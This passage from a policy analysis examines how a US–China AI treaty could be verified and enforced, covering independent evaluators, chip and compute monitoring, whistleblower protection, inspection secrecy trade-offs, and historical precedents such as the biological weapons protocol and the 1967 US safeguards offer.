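In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that constant danger might turn modern countries into garrison states, in which specialists in violence ran society and most work served the military. The Cold War severely tested his warning in the United States, and the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg explained in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) why it did not come true there.

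Friedberg agrees that the Soviet threat pushed the United States toward a stronger state, but he argues that three things countered that pressure. American institutions divided power among many people who could block a proposal, interest groups resisted higher taxes and controls, and widespread distrust of government gave opponents a respectable argument. Truman repeatedly asked for universal military training, but Congress never established it. The government ended the draft in 1973. Plans for Washington to steer industry mostly failed, and the armed forces came to buy most of their weapons from private contractors rather than make them in government arsenals.

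Friedberg's account weakens any claim that rivalry inevitably leads to state control, since most American industry remained in private hands after forty years of nuclear confrontation. By the same reasoning, a treaty that required new federal powers would face the same opponents of state control. The June order's clause against mandatory licensing and the lack of penalties in the September pact suggest that these opponents are still effective.

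But the Cold War state did direct a lot of technology through its budget. In the mid-1960s the federal government paid for about two-thirds of all American research and development, so contractors had to care what it wanted. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, which makes them more independent. However, there are only a few of them, so Washington can pressure each one separately. The resistance Friedberg describes came from whole industries and millions of potential conscripts. A few executives are easier to manage, although their companies can challenge the government in court.

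### Assessors, auditors and automatic checks

Washington could limit its own power by letting independent organisations do some of the checking. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

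Assessors of this kind might notice a large training run that the developer had not declared, because they would see internal plans and meet the researchers. Satellite monitoring does not provide that access. If the law required them only to confirm that the declarations were complete, officials would learn little else about the company.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, but METR lacks the public authority that a treaty would most need. Bank examiners work for regulators that can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct. METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation. A developer that intended to hide a run could narrow the scope of their work or end the arrangement, and the staff have no general duty to tell the U.S. government, let alone China, what they find. Representative Ro Khanna has raised a similar objection to the September pact.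 He wants its auditors to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders.

Financial auditing shows how the failure of private checkers can lead to official oversight. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved its accounts for years, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect audit firms under the supervision of the US securities regulator. For years China kept the board's inspectors from fully examining the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. It relented in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. Private assessors can therefore work across the US-Chinese border, but in this case they needed the backing of a law, an official inspectorate and a credible threat of delisting.

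MacCarthy's proposal also gives auditors a central role. A neutral body would set standards covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against these standards and issue certificates, and websites that distribute models would have to refuse foreign open models without one. The state would still decide who could audit and would still punish violations, so private companies would be exercising a power to forbid on its behalf. The audits would also come too late for the sample duty, because they would take place after the developer had trained the model.

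Automatic checks could reveal less about a developer's work than human inspections. Belfield cites a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen AI chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation. Officials would still need a register, because they can only test chips they know about, and a way to follow up suspicious results, because a busy chip may only be processing customers' requests.

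These methods are better at limiting what the government learns than at replacing its role in enforcement. To keep a treaty commitment, a country needs a domestic authority that can compel uncooperative developers to comply. In the United States, that would be a federal agency backed by a court.

### What a treaty would probably add

The sample duty would almost certainly give the American government more power to monitor AI development, since Washington has no lasting right to advance notice of training runs. It would also add a narrow power to forbid them. The increase would be ordinary by the standards of banking or nuclear regulation, and smaller in some respects than what officials obtained from Anthropic in June 2026 without a treaty.

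A cap would require much more state control, because officials would have to stop companies from training models they wanted to build and could afford. Companies would have to argue with Washington over every exception. The government's power to forbid training would then be central to the industry, even though its owners and customers remained private. A research ban would go further, because it would restrict individual scientists and might remain in force long after the treaty's other rules had ended.

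The case that a treaty would lead the state to direct developers is weaker. Military demand and fear of cyberattacks have so far been the strongest pressures in that direction, and the sample duty would remove neither. It could add to them if foreign inspections brought security officials into the laboratories, or if the Pentagon could use the declarations for its own purposes. Public ownership has even less to do with a treaty. Trump was interested in stakes in AI companies when no binding agreement with China was expected, and a government can fulfill all three duties without owning any shares.

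## Can treaty design make the duties more equal?

Negotiators could make compliance depend less on the differences between the Chinese and American systems by choosing carefully what inspectors check, who sends them and what happens after a breach. They could not remove those differences, since no treaty could give China independent courts or let an American president command private companies.

### Monitoring the hardware

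An American engineer could tell a newspaper about a hidden training run far more safely than a Chinese engineer could. That difference would matter less if foreign inspectors could check directly what large groups of chips were doing.

Inspectors would first need to know where the AI chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method that needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each data centre, count its chips and install cameras to show that none leave. In a more advanced method, each chip would prove its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, since no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could make a different device answer in its place.

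Inspectors would then need to know what the chips had computed. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the register is accurate, inspectors can calculate how much chip time is unexplained and whether it would be enough for a forbidden run.

Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip time, the other 5% is enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is too little to hide a training run of 10²⁶, so the method would work for a sample duty with a threshold at that level. But it is fifteen times the largest run the MIRI draft would permit. A developer that could split its training among seven such sites could hide a run of 10²⁶.

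*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to gather evidence about computing on thousands of chips over several months, and argues that a complete version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
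| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity fits the declared total | Analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | People may lie successfully |
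| National intelligence | Hidden sites and undeclared runs | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices in the first three rows. Until they do, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined country could probably get around them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start, because inspectors with enough physical access can make up for missing technology. Both views are plausible. Inspectors could count chips now, but learning what the chips were computing would require much more access than either government is likely to want to give.

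Monitoring could also create a new inequality if it relied on features inside the chips. American companies design most advanced chips, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip sold there, which Nvidia denied installing. Separate devices attached to the network would be fairer, because the two countries could build them together using older manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues think developing them might take as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside chips.

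All these checks are weakest against chips that inspectors don't know exist. Because some of China's chips are smuggled or made domestically, the United States would be less sure of China's inventory than China could be of America's, at least until inspectors could also monitor chip factories, as the MIRI draft proposes.

### Letting each side check for itself

Scher and colleagues do not expect Washington or Beijing to rely on a neutral inspector, so their draft has each country run its own verification programme, using its intelligence agencies as well as the treaty's inspectors. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives, and neither may interfere with the other's satellites or hide activities from them. This would help the United States because it would not have to rely on a Chinese ministry's claims.

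The draft is weaker when one country suspects an undeclared site in the other. Either may request a challenge inspection, but the executive council must approve it by consensus. The United States and China are the council's first members, so the accused country can block the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it.

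The two vetoes are formally equal, but a veto would probably help a cheating Chinese government more than a cheating American one, because the United States could learn less from Chinese newspapers and courts than China could from American ones.

Neither member of a two-member council can outvote the other, so the simplest remedy would be a yearly quota of inspections that neither side could refuse. Negotiators have struggled to agree on such quotas before. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

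Once the council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Chinese officials could order a data centre to comply, but American officials might first need a warrant, which a judge could refuse. The draft limits these inspections to twenty a year in each country, which would at least keep the burden on courts and companies small.

### Could whistleblowers have the same protection?

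Scher and colleagues propose protecting anyone who reports a treaty violation in good faith, along with relatives and close associates put at risk by the report. Reports could be anonymous. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten the people protected, and companies could not use secrecy agreements to silence them. Countries would offer them asylum and help them travel safely, and mistreating them would itself violate the treaty.

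Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. But the same promises to whistleblowers would offer different protection in each country. An American engineer who lost her job for reporting a training run could hire a lawyer, sue the company and talk to reporters, although she could still risk prosecution if she revealed classified information. A Chinese engineer could not count on a court to enforce the treaty against the state. The National Intelligence Law might also require him to keep the run secret if he had learned of it through intelligence work.

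Asylum helps only people who can leave. China can stop people at the border, as it did with Manus's executives, and relatives who stay behind remain exposed to retaliation. The draft treaty also lets a researcher's home government supervise interviews with foreign inspectors, and few people would describe a secret programme in front of an official from the government running it.

Interviews abroad would be safer, but they are hard to arrange. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to take scientists and their families out of Iraq for interviews. The inspectors held no such interviews before the 2003 invasion.

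Whistleblower protection would therefore probably reveal more about American violations than Chinese ones. It would still be useful when a Chinese company was deceiving Beijing, because the central government would have a reason to protect the informant. It would do least to expose runs that Beijing had ordered. Harack and colleagues also advise against relying mainly on staff to support an agreement, so these protections could supplement hardware monitoring but not replace it.

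### Keeping secrets out of the evidence

More inspection would not make the burdens equal if it exposed one country's secrets more than the other's. A country has to be open enough to show that it is complying, but that openness may also teach a rival how to attack or outcompete it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has prevented many arms agreements.

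Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. Arming succeeds in any period with probability λ, and the watcher detects a failed attempt with probability τ. By avoiding an arms race the two states save a surplus S, which the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. If we leave out the model's discount for future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k,

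where G is what it would gain from arming successfully and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.2, the deal holds once τ reaches 0.25. Inspections raise τ, which helps. But they may also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. In that case no level of access satisfies both sides.

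Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that time covered large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War most agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections despite this trade-off, as a calculated risk when domestic politics makes the future uncertain.

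For AI, the trade-off could hurt either country, because American developers could lose valuable training methods and China could reveal how few advanced chips it has. Daley therefore wants any monitoring to be filterable. It should show whether a country is complying without revealing anything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown this is possible against a hostile state. Even a series of simple totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly when analysts combine them with satellite images and hiring records.

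He also describes how distrust can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

Harack and colleagues suggest one way to limit what inspectors see. A data centre would send inspectors short digital fingerprints of its code and data, which reveal nothing by themselves. Later, the developer would submit the real files to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the fingerprints, test whether the work broke the rules and report only the result. If this worked, an American company could prove it had complied without giving a Chinese inspector its code.

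The MIRI draft takes almost the opposite approach. Its technical body would see the training code and data for every reported run and share what it learned with both governments. That would reassure them, but whichever side had better methods would lose a lot. The draft allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, which would protect state secrets but not ordinary commercial ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites might look unfair.

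### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

Concern about exposing secrets helped defeat an earlier inspection plan that would have applied equally to every country. In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, which the treaty lacked. By spring 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, had produced a complete draft. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production sites. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, with the host country largely controlling what they saw, and could also have investigated suspected violations.

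The main American drug industry group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, supported the ban on biological weapons but opposed routine visits. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and an inspector might steal it by taking a tiny sample. Companies also worried that a visit from weapons inspectors would damage their reputation even if the inspectors found nothing. American negotiators took up many of these concerns and pressed for less intrusive visits.

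On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the US ambassador to the talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, said the United States could not accept the text even with changes. He argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would put business and defence secrets at risk. That December the Bush administration tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the protocol was never adopted.

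Industry was only part of the reason. The government also had secrets of its own. That September, *The New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see how easily terrorists could do so. Washington also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. European drug companies shared some of the American industry's worries about visits, yet the European Union supported the text.

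The technology made all of these disputes harder to settle. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley applies their ideas to a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons and may stand in a factory that holds unrelated commercial secrets. A frontier data centre is easier to find, but it too can serve paying customers and armed forces at the same time.

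Identical duties under the protocol were a heavier burden on countries with large biotechnology industries, because they had more sites to declare and more secrets to lose. Private companies had no vote on the protocol, but they could influence whether the United States accepted it. American AI developers would be in a similar position and could lobby openly against a treaty. Chinese developers might share their objections but would find it harder to stop an agreement that China's leadership wanted.

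American chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it, partly because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. AI negotiators could likewise test inspections with developers before fixing the rules, and give companies in participating countries better access to chips or customers.

### The American offer of 1967

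In the 1960s the United States was on the favored side of an argument about unequal inspections. It was negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them and open their civilian nuclear industries to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that already had nuclear weapons would not have to admit inspectors.

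America's allies objected that this would put their companies at a disadvantage. ACDA (2025), a declassified history from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, records that West Germany and its neighbours feared industrial espionage by inspectors. They also complained that France, as a nuclear power, would escape inspections that its five partners in Euratom, the European nuclear community, had to accept. Canada was particularly worried about discrimination.

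American officials replied that a country could veto individual inspectors, and they asked Britain to join them in voluntarily opening civilian plants to inspection. The Soviet Union refused to allow inspections on its territory, so the treaty could not remove the inequality. In December 1967, President Johnson answered the complaint by offering to open American nuclear facilities. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves" (quoted in Hibbs (2013), *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*).

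The offer had the political effect Johnson wanted. DTIRP, a US defence programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections, says the American offer and a similar British one were instrumental in persuading major industrial countries to accept the treaty. But American companies faced few inspections. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, lists more than 250 of its licensed facilities as eligible for inspection, but the international agency has chosen only a small number and has since withdrawn from several of them. The US government can also remove a site from the list at any time.

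Hibbs explains that inspections cost money and would usually reveal little of value in a country that already had nuclear weapons. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that monitoring nuclear material at about 875 locations in eight nuclear-armed countries would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, when the International Atomic Energy Agency was using 8,200 for all its work. So a German plant had to accept regular inspections, while most American plants faced only the possibility of one.

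Johnson's offer shows that a government may open private businesses to foreign inspectors purely to reassure other countries about fairness. It also shows that businesses can be equally eligible for inspection and still bear very unequal burdens. An AI treaty would be different because both countries would be looking for violations, so inspectors would have good reason to visit large data centres in each. But neither country could keep the right to remove sites from the list, since a cheating government would remove the site it wanted to hide.

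### Same results, different institutions

In 1967 the allies also demanded to keep their own inspectors. Euratom already inspected its members' nuclear plants, and the United States proposed accepting those inspections as equivalent to the international agency's. According to ACDA, the Soviet Union dismissed this as inspection by allies. The final treaty let countries make inspection agreements with the agency individually or as a group. Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom kept its inspectors and the agency verified their findings.

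Negotiators of an AI treaty could use the same principle. The treaty would set the results each country had to achieve, such as a complete declaration thirty days before a large training run, accurate records and quick answers to questions. Each government would choose which agency and legal powers to use to achieve them. The draft by Scher and colleagues already partly does this.

Letting each country choose how to enforce the treaty would reduce the pressure on Washington to copy Chinese methods. Congress could rely on licences, fines and courts, while China could use its ministries. A promise to set up an independent regulator would mean little in China, but inspectors could check whether a Chinese agency's chip inventory was correct.

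A country can look compliant until its reporting system fails. Negotiators could reduce that risk by testing the system regularly, for example by having each side ask about a few declared runs and check the answers against data-centre records. The MIRI draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Equal deadlines would put more pressure on an American agency that had to collect records from unwilling companies, but Congress could relieve much of that pressure by requiring companies to keep the records ready.

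Letting each country choose its own institutions would not help if Congress acted slowly. The treaty could therefore take effect only after both governments had shown that their laws and agencies were working. The United States was in breach of its declaration duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention from the first day, and this condition would prevent a repeat. However, either legislature could delay the treaty indefinitely, and developers could rush to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

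### Suspending duties step by step

A country that suspected cheating would need a response stronger than complaining but short of leaving the treaty. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. International law already lets one party to a two-country treaty suspend all or part of it after a serious breach by the other. Writing the steps into the treaty would make the response faster and more predictable.

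If a declaration did not match a data centre's records, for example, the other side could ask for an explanation within five days and then for an extra inspection. If the host refused, the other side could stop sending its own declarations until the inspection took place. This would partly address the American fear of being bound while China cheated, because the United States would not have to keep sending declarations that it no longer received in return.

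How much this deters cheating depends on the duty. If one country broke a cap, the other could suspend its own obligations and resume training, so the cheater would no longer benefit from the other's restraint. The sample duty doesn't limit training, so a cheater would lose only its advance warning of foreign runs, and might accept that loss to hide an important run of its own. The sample duty would therefore need other penalties, such as losing access to chips or cloud services. For now those would hurt China more, since its developers still use foreign chips.

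The MIRI draft lists many more responses, from closer monitoring and sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. But its council needs consensus to find that anyone has broken the agreement, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft does let a country take protective action without waiting for the council, which is dangerous because an accused country could veto the formal measures and still be attacked.

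Letting each country suspend its matching duties on its own would avoid the veto, but either side could then exaggerate a suspicious power reading to escape a treaty it had come to dislike. It would help if duties resumed after perhaps sixty days unless the suspending country published evidence or the other side had refused an inspection. The US Congress would also need to decide in advance who could suspend companies' reporting duties. Otherwise, a president might lack clear authority to do so, while Beijing could send its developers new instructions the same day.
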